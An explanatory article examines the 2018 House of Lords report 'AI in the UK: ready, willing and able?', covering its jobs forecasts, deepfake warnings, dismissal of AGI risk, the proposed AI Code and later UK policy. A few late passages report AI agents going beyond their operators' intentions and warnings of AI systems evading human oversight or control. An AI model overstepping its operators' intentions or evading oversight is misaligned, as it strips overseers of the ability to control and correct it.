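# The House of Lords report "AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?" (2018)

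## What was the report, and what did it expect AI to do to work and society?

*AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (2018) is a report on artificial intelligence (AI) by a select committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. A select committee is a group of members of one House that takes evidence on a subject and publishes recommendations. The government does not have to follow them, but ministers reply in writing and the House then debates the report. The committee published this report on 16 April 2018 as HL Paper 100. It received the government's reply on 28 June, according to UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

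The Lords appointed the committee on 29 June 2017, with 13 members from across the parties and a Liberal Democrat chairman, Lord Clement-Jones. The committee considered five questions: how AI affects everyday life, what opportunities it offers the country, what risks it carries, how to engage the public responsibly, and what ethical issues it raises. Members received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December 2017. They also took a lesson in programming a neural network. Lord Clement-Jones praised their high degree of unanimity in the Lords debate of November 2018 (Parallel Parliament, 2018).

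Witnesses offered dozens of definitions of AI. The committee adopted the government's, which covers technologies that can do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising speech or translating, and added that current systems can usually learn or adapt. It distinguished narrow AI, which performs specific tasks within a limited range, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that would have the full range of human intellectual abilities and might surpass them. The report uses "AI" to mean narrow AI unless it states otherwise, because the committee saw little or no progress towards AGI. Most recent progress in narrow AI had come from deep learning, which is machine learning using neural networks with many layers. A neural network consists of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. In a deep network that recognises pictures,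 early layers detect edges, later layers combine them into features, and the last layer identifies the object, such as a turtle.

### A day among AI systems

The report opens with a short story about an ordinary day. A phone alarm rings at the best moment in its owner's sleep cycle. A voice assistant reads out the news, which includes a video of an MP attacking her party leader. The MP says someone copied her face into the footage. At work, an email that appears to come from the owner's partner asks for bank details. It matches his writing style perfectly but is probably fake. A hospital gives the result of a chest X-ray immediately, and the bank's helpful "Sarah" turns out to be software. That night, the house starts the washing machine automatically when everyone seems to be asleep.

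The committee footnoted nearly every item with a product or research, and said that each sentence described something in use or about to be. It did so because it believed AI was no longer science fiction and was already part of people's lives, unnoticed. It compared AI to electricity, which began with a few niche uses before almost everything came to depend on it. Members thought many of the current hopes and fears were "out of kilter with reality" and wanted attention on more mundane but still pressing risks. Starting from existing products limited speculation, but it also meant that the report's predictions mostly extended what companies were selling in early 2018.

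Even so, parts of the story went slightly beyond the evidence in its footnotes. "Sarah" sounds just like a person and arranges a replacement bank card over the phone, but the footnote cites only chatbots for routine queries and an experiment by the bank NatWest with an AI persona in its branches. Some large firms began using AI voice agents much later. Virgin Media O2, a British telecoms company, announced in September 2026 that it was gradually introducing one, at first for selected broadband faults that make up a small share of its calls, as EconoTimes reported in *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls*.

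### The jobs forecasts

Employment was among the most contentious subjects of the inquiry. The committee received estimates that between 10% and 50% of jobs in developed economies were at risk over the following 10 to 20 years. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne started the trend for precise figures in 2013. They asked which occupations current or near-future technology could take over, and concluded that around 47% of US employment was at risk. Jeremy Bowles applied the same method to the European Union and got 54%. In 2016 economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, looked at the tasks within each job instead, and found that most jobs included some work that would be left for people. For example, an office job might consist of filing, scheduling and calming angry clients. Software that files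 and schedules may be enough for the occupation-based method to count the whole job as at risk. The task-based method takes into account that someone would still have to calm the clients, so the job would change rather than disappear.

John Hawksworth and Richard Berriman of the consultancy PwC used the task method in 2017 and estimated that up to 30% of existing UK jobs were at high risk of automation by the 2030s. The share was highest in transport and storage, at 56%, followed by manufacturing at 46%. They also expected economic growth to create enough new jobs to keep total employment roughly unchanged, which people who quote the 30% often leave out. The PwC and Frey–Osborne figures cover different countries, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much the choice of method affects the estimate.

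Among the witnesses, businesses and AI developers mostly expected AI to have a moderate or even positive effect on work, taking over tasks and making the remaining human work more productive. Think tanks and charities feared that many manual and office jobs might disappear too quickly for people to find other work. The boldest forecast came from the company Contact Centre Systems, which told the committee that customer service would need about 40% fewer people by 2020 and 70% fewer by 2025. It counted 7,500 contact centres in the UK with just under a million staff, so by its estimate 400,000 people would have to retrain or move elsewhere in the business by 2020, and 700,000 by 2025.

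Richard Susskind, who writes on the future of the professions, objected to forecasting AI's effect on jobs at all, telling the committee that there is "no evidence from the future". He did not think that analysing tasks instead of whole jobs had solved the problem, because employers do not automate an existing job piece by piece. They reorganise the work around the new technology, so the old list of tasks no longer describes it. He called many of the predicted job losses "entirely unreliable" and thought job creation even harder to predict. The think tank Future Advocacy added that employers will not necessarily automate every task that a machine could do.

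These objections partly persuaded the committee. It concluded that forecasts of jobs lost, improved and created were "inevitably speculative", and asked for continuous analysis of how AI was developing in the UK. It still expected AI to disrupt both blue- and white-collar work over the coming decades. It based this partly on the decline of manufacturing, which employed nearly 40% of British workers in 1901 and about 9% in 2011, a fall caused at least in part by automation.

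The report proposed training as the remedy. Parliament's summary from the same day, *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), states that retraining "will become a lifelong necessity". The committee backed the government's planned National Retraining Scheme and wanted industry to match the public money. That is a reasonable policy for people who distrust forecasts, since some retraining is useful under most of them. But choosing what to teach still requires predicting which skills will be needed. The scheme's first priorities were digital skills and construction. Susskind doubted that retraining could always bridge the gap, because a lorry driver made redundant by autonomous vehicles would rarely have the schooling to become, say, a software engineer.

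### The contact-centre forecast in 2025 and 2026

Both dates in the contact-centre prediction have passed. No 2025 headcount using the witness's definition is available, so the prediction can only be tested indirectly, but the evidence mostly points the same way.

Most contact centre work is still phone calls to human staff. ContactBabel, a research firm whose figures appear in *Contact Centre Leaders say the same thing*, found that live calls made up 63.4% of inbound contacts at the end of 2025, down from 67.8% ten years earlier. In the same research, 54% of UK respondents expected call volumes to fall and 21% expected them to rise; managers have been expecting a fall for years. The live-call shares don't show whether volumes fell, because they would be the same if every channel had shrunk at the same rate. They do rule out the simplest version of the forecast, in which customers stop talking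 to people and accept a machine instead.

IBISWorld, a market research company, put employment in the UK call-centre industry at 40,180 in 2025, after an average decline of 3.5% over the previous five years. If that is an annual rate, the industry lost about 16% of its staff, well short of 70%. The figure covers far fewer people than the witness's million, presumably because most customer-service staff work directly for banks, energy suppliers and government departments. The worldwide decline is smaller and more recent. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, with year-on-year falls in each of the last eight quarters and in none of the 62 before them.

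By 2025, two-thirds of the organisations in a UK trade survey were using or piloting AI, according to Call Centre Helper's *Research Reveals Growing Workloads Across UK Contact Centres*. Slow adoption therefore does not explain why the forecast fell short. Yet 52.6% of the 300 UK decision makers that the software supplier MaxContact surveyed for *Workload squeeze* reported a heavier workload for their staff, up from 42% in 2024. This could mean that AI has saved less labour than buyers hoped, or that fewer people are sharing the same work.

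Larger cuts have since begun to appear. IBTimes UK reported in *British Gas Owner's AI Drive Leaves 1,300 Call Centre Workers Without Jobs* (2026) that Centrica, the owner of British Gas, is cutting 1,300 customer-service jobs. This may be the witness's prediction coming true late, but the cause is disputed. According to CXM's *British Gas Cuts 1,300 Contact Centre Jobs With the Spectre of AI*, the GMB union says chatbots are replacing all 1,300 workers, while the company attributes 500 of the losses to fewer customers calling. The company mentioned AI tools when it announced the other 800, but its chief executive, Chris O'Shea, denied that AI was driving the cuts. Both sides have an interest in how the cuts are explained, and better automated service may be part of why fewer customers call.

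The forecast was badly wrong about timing and scale, but perhaps not about direction. Similar forecasts continue. In *AI Will Reshape Customer Service Jobs In Dramatic Ways*, the consultancy Forrester now expects AI to eliminate 49% of current customer-service jobs by 2030.

### The wider jobs outlook

The committee's own outlook was much harder to prove wrong than the witness's, because almost any result would fit it. It held that AI would improve many jobs, eliminate many others and create many that nobody could yet name. The testable parts are its caution about numbers and its expectation that disruption would reach office workers as well as manual workers.

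On the first point, the government was in a similar position eight years later. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (January 2026) put around 70% of UK workers in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or enhance. About half of those workers are in roles where AI is more likely to assist than to replace them. Between 2022 and 2025, UK job adverts fell by 38% for highly exposed occupations and by 21% for the least exposed, according to the consultancy McKinsey.

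The government did not conclude that AI was the cause. Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not what firms have installed, so Future Advocacy's 2017 objection still applies. Interest rates are another possible explanation. They began to rise in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and they hit finance, information and professional services hard, which are the sectors with the greatest exposure. A Danish study using detailed records found no measurable effect of AI adoption on workers' earnings or hours, even among people who used it every day. Hospitality, which has little exposure to AI, accounted for 53% of UK job losses between October 2024 and August 2025.

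The second expectation has held up better, and office workers may be affected first. One UK study in the government's review linked higher exposure to AI with fewer job postings. The fall was concentrated in high-salary occupations, with no significant change in low-salary ones, but postings recovered after about 20 months. The number of 16- to 24-year-olds working in computer programming fell by 44% in one year. The government would not attribute that drop directly to AI either, but it is awkward for a retraining policy that began with digital skills. Jobs requiring AI skills made up 2.2% of UK postings in 2025, according to PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), too few to absorb many displaced workers.

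More employers seem to be planning job cuts because of AI. In November 2025 the professional body for personnel managers reported that 17% of UK employers expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year, a finding that a member of the Lords put to ministers in Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025). By October 2026 the accountancy firm Deloitte found that 52% of UK finance chiefs expected to cut headcount because of AI, according to The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026). The jump from 17% to 52% overstates the change, because the two surveys asked different people and Deloitte's respondents represent large companies. Both figures are also predictions, but a finance chief describing next year's budget knows more than a consultant describing the 2030s, so Susskind's objection applies less to these plans than to extrapolations.

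### Productivity and the division of the gains

Witnesses perhaps mentioned higher productivity, or more output per hour worked, more than any other benefit. The committee was cautiously optimistic too. It recalled that economists had struggled to find gains from the computers of the 1970s and 1980s in the productivity statistics, and that some thought those gains had arrived late, in the 1990s. It worried more about which businesses would adopt AI than about what AI could do. Of the country's 5.7 million small and medium-sized businesses, 5.4 million employed fewer than ten people, and many had not adopted the digital tools already available.

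That worry was justified. On the UK government's figures for mid-2025, 36% of firms with 250 or more employees had adopted AI, against 14% of those with five to nine. In firms that had it, fewer than a third of employees used it. In experiments, AI reduced the time spent on particular writing tasks by 59% and on software development tasks by 56%. Over half of the firms using AI reported that it had made them more productive, but these were their own assessments, and there was little robust statistical evidence that companies which adopt more AI are more productive overall. The experiments also predate more capable AI agents, which carry out long pieces of work on their own, so AI's effect on productivity may change quickly.

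Witnesses warned the committee that AI built on very large datasets would concentrate wealth and power in the few organisations that held the data and expertise. The committee called the risk of greater social and regional inequality "very real" and asked the government for a plan to deal with it. The committee was not yet convinced by a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whether or not they work.

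Most experts expected highly skilled workers to take a growing share of income while the low-skilled struggled. David Autor, an economist of work and automation, partly disagreed. He thought some low- and medium-skilled jobs would resist automation and some highly skilled but routine ones would not. The fall in postings for well-paid jobs fits his view better than the majority's, although postings reflect hiring, not wages, and don't show how the owners of the technology have fared. Olly Buston of Future Advocacy expected most of London to do well and parts of the Midlands and the north of England to suffer most. His warning about geography looks sounder, since the British Gas cuts fall on Glasgow, Edinburgh, Cardiff, Leicester, Stockport and Leeds.

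### Faked audio and video

The report later returns, more seriously, to the subject of the opening story about an MP. Researchers had already made videos in which public figures appeared to say things they had never said, and the committee saw an application at the BBC that could copy anyone's voice with relative ease. It expected people with little money or expertise to carry out this kind of manipulation on an industrial scale, and feared that nobody would be able to trust anything they saw or heard. It also relayed warnings that AI would tailor political messages to individuals and further limit people to news that suited their existing opinions. The committee urged the government and Ofcom, the communications regulator, to commission research and look for countermeasures "as a matter of urgency".

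The prediction that forgery would become cheap followed almost directly from the demonstrations. The prediction that trust would collapse was an inference about people, and the committee gave no date or measure for it, so it cannot be proved wrong in the way the contact-centre forecast was. Counting fakes would not test it either, because people may not be able to tell which recordings are fake. In the story, experts argue over the video of the MP and nobody establishes whether it is false. A politician who really had attacked her leader in private could give the same defence. The harm the committee feared would therefore show up in how people treat genuine recordings, including those that someone powerful would prefer them to doubt.

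## Why did the report set general AI and existential risk aside?

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wanted ministers to think about dangers such as forged video. It gave much less attention to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, and to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Its report has a chapter on mitigating AI's risks, with sections on legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons, but none on losing control of a very capable system. Three claims in the report explain this choice: research had made little or no progress towards artificial general intelligence, superintelligent machines were a remote prospect, and talk of them drew attention away from nearer problems.

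### What the committee based its view on

The claim about progress has a single footnote, to written evidence from Michael Wooldridge, then head of computer science at Oxford. According to the transcript in the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, Viscount Ridley asked Wooldridge to explain the claim at the first hearing, on 10 October 2017, and Lord Giddens called it "rather central". Wooldridge replied that general AI was the dream of conscious, self-aware machines that could hold conversations like the one in the room. He described his view as possibly provocative and a subject for a pint of beer, and said that general AI was not in sight but not impossible.

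Under the committee's definition, AGI only has to simulate human intellectual abilities convincingly, so it need not be conscious. Wooldridge could be right that nobody was close to building a conscious machine, even while other researchers made progress towards one that does most intellectual work. A machine of the second kind is enough to pose a risk, because a cyberattack does the same damage whether or not the system that planned it is conscious.

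Lord Giddens's own doubts had a similar weakness. He could not see how AI would ever master meaning, and he cited the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook and produces convincing Chinese answers without understanding them. But the person still gives good answers, so Searle's argument, if it works, limits what a machine understands, not what it can do. Nick Bostrom, who ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied to Giddens that older programs manipulated a symbol for "apple" without being able to recognise one, whereas newer systems learn from pictures of apples and could learn from handling them.

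The evidence that general AI was remote was weaker still. The committee took this view from witnesses connected with AI development and attached no date or probability to it, although estimates existed. *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a think-tank article that criticised the report just after publication, cited a 2017 survey in which AI researchers on average gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years, or by about 2062. That date is remote for a government budget, but a child born in the year of the report would be 44 by then. The same researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and language models were doing that years earlier.

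Many witnesses thought that Hollywood and sensational journalism had frightened the public about distant threats, and the report cites John Naughton and Toby Walsh for the view that this distracted from more immediate ones. Some also feared that AI would face hostility like that towards genetically modified crops in the 1990s. People who build AI have an obvious interest in reducing public worry, though that does not make them wrong. Other witnesses blamed researchers for exaggerating AI's potential to win grants. In its summary, the committee adopted the first group's opinion as its own, calling the real risks "far more mundane".

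### The evidence that pointed the other way

Members had received warnings about the longer term. Beard (2017) devoted one of the three sections of *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* to the catastrophic risk that future AI could pose, with help from colleagues at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Future of Humanity Institute's written evidence was also explicit about long-term safety, according to *Artificial Intelligence?*. The idea was older than recent Hollywood films. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, had told an earlier Commons inquiry that Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good were both convinced that machines would one day be smarter than people (*Written evidence submitted by Professor Huw Price (ROB0031)*). The committee's history of AI treats Turing as a founder of the field but does not mention this belief.

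Eight committee members visited DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, in September 2017. Their hosts said they aimed to develop the world's first general-purpose learning machine, able to adapt to any task. They also said that AI was in its infancy and that no one could fully comprehend what future systems would be able to do. They were admitting uncertainty rather than giving a warning, and they were more worried about premature regulation. The committee counted Britain's leading AI companies among the country's main strengths, but treated the stated goal of one of them as too distant to plan for.

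In Cambridge that November, Price told six members that researchers needed to cover both short- and long-term issues. Sarah Dillon, who studied stories about AI, said that the real danger was systems that were incompetent, or whose values did not match society's well enough, rather than malevolent machines. Much of what existential risk researchers worry about fits that description. Another group told members that there were no good benchmarks for measuring progress in projects such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go. If so, the committee had little basis for stating how much progress there had been towards general AI.

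The committee published the notes of both visits as appendices, and the report's summary made no recommendation about superintelligence. The report still drew on these researchers, citing work by the Oxford and Cambridge centres on how criminals might use AI to personalise fraudulent emails. Three contributors to Beard's evidence spoke to members in Cambridge, but they discussed hackers and an arms race between nations.

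The committee's questions also limited discussion of general AI and existential risk. Its chairman asked Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made him the best-known writer on the subject, for the biggest opportunities and risks "over the coming decade". In reply, Bostrom talked about surveillance, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. He brought up the transition to an "era" of machine intelligence only later, in an answer about ethics, and added that this had no bearing on current systems.

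### Whether slow progress justified waiting

The committee's best defence is the field's history, which gave members good reason to discount new promises of thinking machines. In the 1960s some experts expected to solve machine intelligence within a generation. Sir James Lighthill, who reviewed British AI research in 1973, doubted that general-purpose AI would arrive in the twentieth century, if at all, and a historical appendix to the report calls his assessments "arguably prescient". The 1980s brought expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and the £350 million Alvey programme, which failed to make British IT firms more competitive. Enthusiasm then collapsed in a second "AI winter", and DARPA, the US defence research agency, cut its AI funding by a third between 1987 and 1989.

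Some people who took existential risk seriously were content with the report. *Artificial Intelligence?* had suggested that the committee consult Lord Rees, the astrophysicist who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. When the Lords debated the report that November, Rees welcomed it as "timely and balanced" and said that AI was "still at the baby stage" (Rees, 2018, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*).

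But the record of booms and disappointments shows that people forecast AI badly, not that they always expect too much. Lighthill was right about the twentieth century, which had ended before the committee reported. The committee thought investment would probably last this time because companies were selling products that used AI. It also accepted, in a footnote, that some histories exaggerate the optimism of the 1960s and that many computer scientists had made far more moderate predictions.

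Even a low probability of catastrophe can justify some preparation. Suppose, for illustration, that members had put the chance of AI killing everyone in the UK this century at 1%. With a population of about 66 million, the expected loss would be 660,000 lives. Preparation may also need to begin before the danger is clear. If learning to control such a system takes 15 years and clear signs of its arrival appear only five years ahead, a government that waits for those signs will start ten years too late.

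A small chance of an enormous loss justifies spending only if there is something useful to spend the money on. In 2018 it was far from obvious what that would be, and Beard warned in his evidence that government intervention could make the problem worse as well as better. Still, the committee had cheap options. It could have asked ministers to fund safety research, or to track progress towards general AI as it wanted them to track AI's effect on jobs.

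Viscount Ridley gave another reason for scepticism at a hearing on cybersecurity. He remembered blood-curdling presentations, 10 or 15 years earlier, about viruses that would make computing impossible, and said this had not happened. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for data science and AI, partly credited government bodies and companies that had improved their defences, so the warnings may look exaggerated now partly because people acted on them.

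Attention is limited, and the committee had less than nine months to cover subjects from NHS data to the school curriculum. But it relayed the witnesses' complaint about distraction without any example of a nearer problem that anyone had neglected because of superintelligence. Some of the work on nearer and more distant problems is also the same. Dillon's description fits both a recruitment tool that copies old prejudices and a future, much more capable system that pursues the wrong goal, and methods for understanding how a network reaches its decisions would help with both.

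### The warning about deep learning

The committee also doubted that deep learning would keep advancing as quickly. Witnesses said that the technique needed large datasets and a lot of processing power, just as the growth in cheap processing seemed to be slowing. It was also poor at transfer learning (applying knowledge from one task to an apparently unrelated one). The Foundation for Responsible Robotics thought that the technology might plateau once researchers had picked the "low hanging fruit", and the report notes a similar warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. More optimistic witnesses pointed to chips designed for AI. The committee concluded that the focus on deep learning might distract from research that could contribute to the next big advances, and asked the government and universities to support other approaches.

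Those advances came from deep learning. In June 2017, the month the Lords appointed the committee, Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design that works well with very large amounts of text. Developers trained larger and larger transformers to predict the next word, and found that a single model could translate, summarise, answer exam questions and write programs without separate training for each. Witnesses had said that deep learning was weak at this kind of transfer between tasks.

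Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in a written statement that by September 2026 frontier models, the most capable ones available, could use digital tools and complete long, complex tasks with little or no human involvement (Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026)). Government testers had found that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well ahead of that trend.

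People may still dispute whether to call such systems AGI, but they do not fit the report's description of narrow AI, and "little to no progress" would be indefensible now. Part of the problem was that the report used only two categories. Tarassenko (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Debate*, recommended a scale from Google DeepMind that keeps the distinction between narrow and general systems but adds five levels of ability, from matching an unskilled person to outperforming every human. On such a scale, a general system can improve for years before anyone has to decide whether it counts as AGI.

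The committee's advice to fund a variety of research was still sensible. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, had dismissed neural networks as "sterile", and much of the field agreed for decades. A government that paid only for the fashionable method in the 1980s would have backed expert systems and missed deep learning. Witnesses who expected progress from combining techniques were partly right. Prowler.io, a Cambridge start-up, showed members a hybrid that included reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Developers now routinely use that technique to train language models.

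Members wanted to fund research into unfashionable ideas because nobody could tell where the next breakthrough would come from. It is odd that they did not apply the same humility to risk, and instead took the lack of a breakthrough in general AI as a reason to set its dangers aside.

### How official views changed

By September 2021, the government had moved away from the committee's position. One sentence in its National AI Strategy, which was mostly about growth, stated that the government took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI, meaning AGI whose goals differ from what people want.

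A much bigger change followed the release of ChatGPT. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak's government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The 2018 report had also proposed a global summit, but on norms for AI in general. Within a week of the 2023 summit, MPs questioned Sunak's representative there, Matt Clifford, at a hearing of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Sunak's government also set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

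The Lords were slower to change their minds. Their Communications and Digital Committee held hearings on *Large language models* in 2023. In its final report of February 2024, the committee judged it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and highly likely that they would not within ten. It repeated the 2018 worry about distraction but, unlike the 2018 committee, gave timeframes, so readers can check its judgement.

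Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, also warned in an annual lecture of AI systems that may evade human oversight. A peer quoted his warning in a Lords debate published by Westminster Brief.

Clement-Jones, who chaired the 2018 committee, later changed his mind. In the debate *Superintelligent AI* on 29 January 2026, he said he was "increasingly alarmed" and supported prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree on how to do it safely and the public strongly supports it (Clement-Jones, 2026). He argued that a government cannot regulate something more intelligent than the regulator "just sector by sector". His committee had recommended regulation by sector in 2018, with narrow systems in mind.

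In *Superintelligent AI*, Lloyd (2026) replied for the government that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, 10 or 20 years. She said the institute had tested more than 30 models and was tracking abilities that might help AI evade human control, and that £15 million was going to alignment research. She announced no legislation. Parallel Parliament (2026) records that five days later a peer cited a new international scientific assessment that found general-purpose AI improving faster than expected, and asked for an expert commission on superintelligence. The minister responded by pointing to the institute's existing work.

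Pressure to restrict advanced AI grew after a summer in which AI agents went beyond their operators' intentions. Narayan described such incidents to Parliament, including at least one at the AI Security Institute. Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill banning superintelligence, and that the government answered that a ban was not the right approach. They were a small minority of Parliament's roughly 1,400 members. Mansfield (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that the Plaid Cymru MP planned to ask for binding rules and an international agreement.

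On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and might soon improve itself without human direction, as Self reported in *Burnham* (2026). He called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI systems, a principle set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Domestic policy was still for existing regulators to regulate most AI at the point of use, as a minister had confirmed two months earlier in Goldsmith and Wood's exchange *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That approach might not keep people in control, because a developer could lose control of a model during testing, before any customer had used it.

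## What was the AI Code, and what rules did the report propose?

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had also recommended relying on existing regulators in 2018. It wanted to add an AI Code, a voluntary set of ethical rules that any company or public body developing or using AI could sign. The committee suggested five principles as a starting point:

1. People should develop AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
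2. AI should be intelligible and fair.
3. Nobody should use AI to weaken people's privacy or their rights over their data, whether they are individuals, families or whole communities.
4. All citizens have a right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI.
5. AI should never have the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people.

A company could follow the first three principles fairly directly. The fourth is effectively a demand on the government, since no software firm can educate every citizen. The fifth could rule out weapons that armies already use, depending on the definition of "autonomous", which the committee's witnesses could not agree on.

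A recent case informed the principle on data. The Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind the personal data of around 1.6 million patients to test an app that detects kidney injury. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had broken the law. The app did not use AI, but the committee heard that some organisations were reluctant to share data with companies because they did not know what was acceptable, and it hoped a code would make this clear.

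### How the code would work

The committee asked the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an advisory body the government was setting up, to draw up the code "with a degree of urgency". The Alan Turing Institute and the AI Council, a planned industry-led body, would contribute. Some sectors would need their own versions. The committee also wanted checklists for the people who design and run AI systems, concrete examples, and a requirement that organisations at least consider having an ethics board.

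An outside body, perhaps the CDEI, would check whether signatories kept to the code, advise those that fell short and, in extreme cases, withdraw the seal of approval. An insurer that signed the code and then set its prices with a system nobody could explain might lose the seal and some customers, but it could keep using the system unless it had also broken an existing law.

Several companies already had their own principles. IBM announced three in January 2017, and Sage, which makes accounting software, announced five that June. Kriti Sharma of Sage had taken the company's principles to 1,500 AI developers in London but told the committee that the effort would fail if each firm worked alone. In 2016 the government put six principles for public-sector data scientists out to consultation, but a year later Jerry Fishenden, an expert on digital government, could find no sign of any consultation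 taking place.

### Why the committee did not want an AI law

Some witnesses thought existing law was enough. Bradley Love of the Alan Turing Institute pointed out that it already covered faulty products and malicious computer code. Others preferred to move in stages. The law firm Kemp Little warned that very specific legislation can be almost out of date by the time it takes effect. A third group wanted immediate action. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics feared that biased algorithms would perpetuate injustice, and the law firm Bristows argued that robust regulation helps people trust risky industries such as aviation. But few witnesses could say which rules they wanted.

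The committee decided that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". Chris Reed, a professor of electronic commerce law, had told it that nobody could write one set of rules for all AI. A system that reads X-rays and one that recommends films may use similar techniques, but a medical regulator already understands the harm a missed tumour can do and has no reason to deal with film recommendations. Fishenden added that if the law regulated only "AI" software, some companies would stop using the label. This is a good argument against a law that depends on the label, but Parliament could write one that depends on what a system does, such as refusing people credit.

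The privacy group Big Brother Watch wanted a new body to oversee AI. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, thought a new regulator might overlap with many others. The committee again preferred the existing regulators, though it knew this could mean a lot of extra work for them. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, said that preparing for new data protection law already felt a little like changing a tyre on a moving car. The committee therefore wanted the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, to advise on whether regulators had enough resources.

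The committee thought the code could become the basis for a law if one proved necessary. It asked the government's new Office for AI to work with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) to look for gaps in existing regulation, but did not say what kind of gap, or how much harm, would justify a law.

### Whether a voluntary code could work

Mike Lynch, a technology entrepreneur, told the committee that voluntary measures could not work and law was needed, because people did not agree on what was acceptable. The word "fair" in the second principle illustrates his point. A lender might approve 70% of applicants from one ethnic group and 50% from another because their average incomes differ. Signatories could disagree about whether this is fair, since people with equal incomes get equal treatment but the groups have different approval rates.

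Enforcement was the other weakness. Timothy Lanfear of the chip company Nvidia struggled to explain how the company made staff aware of its ethical principles or ensured that they complied. "As a technologist it is not my core thinking", he said. The committee suspected that he was not alone and worried about a "meaningless box-ticking exercise".

The report proposed the checklists and examples to address vagueness, and outside oversight, possibly followed by a law, to address weak enforcement. Eileen Burbidge, another witness, also argued that companies with visible ethical standards would win more customers. That may be true of a company selling a voice assistant, but people refused a loan or a welfare payment often cannot go elsewhere, and a company with something to hide could decline to sign the code.

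### The proposed summit and later principles

The committee thought vague talk of Britain "leading" in AI was unrealistic, given how much the United States and China were investing. It thought a role in AI ethics was more realistic, and asked the government to hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to develop a common framework for ethical AI. The government did not mention a summit in its reply, and the one eventually held at Bletchley Park in 2023 focused on the most capable models.

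The OECD adopted five principles for AI in May 2019. In March 2023 the UK government published another five in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, for existing regulators to apply in their own sectors.

| Subject | AI Code (2018) | OECD (2019) | UK regulators (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to society | Yes | Yes | No separate principle |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
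| Privacy | Yes | Part of a principle on human-centred values | No separate principle |
| Education | A right of all citizens | Separate advice to governments | No |
| Safety and security | No separate principle | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | No separate principle | Yes | Yes |
| Challenging a decision | No | Part of the principle on transparency | Yes |
| No autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive | Yes | No | No |

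The most obvious omission from the Lords' list is accountability, since none of the five principles covers who must answer for harm. Neither the OECD's list nor the 2023 principles contain anything as absolute as the Lords' fifth principle. The overlap between the lists does not show that the committee influenced the later two, because these ideas were already in circulation before it reported. IBM and Sage had both included transparency in 2017, and Sage had also included accountability.

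### The intelligibility rule

The committee's strictest rule was that it was "not acceptable" to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. Where deep neural networks could not yet do this, developers might have to delay using them for particular purposes.

The rule fits poorly with the committee's opposition to blanket regulation because it applies to every sector. The committee proposed guidance from the CDEI and standards agreed by industry instead of a general law. It wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems, "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy", only in safety-critical fields.

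An AI system can be intelligible in two ways. Technical transparency lets experts see how the system works, for example by reading its source code. Explainability means the system can present the information and logic behind a decision in a form people understand. The committee thought technical transparency might be impossible for some systems and expected explanations to be more useful to most people. The right explanation depends on who is asking. The owner of a self-driving car may want to know why it chose a certain route, but someone investigating a crash needs much more detail.

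For example, a lender might use a neural network to decide loan applications. One applicant earns £24,000, owes £9,000 and has missed two payments. The network turns these facts and the applicant's postcode into numbers, combines them using thousands of weights learned from past loans, and estimates a 14% chance of default. The lender refuses anyone above 10%. With complete technical transparency, an expert could repeat the arithmetic and also get 14%, but might still be unable to tell the applicant why the loan was refused, because no single weight stands for "missed payments".

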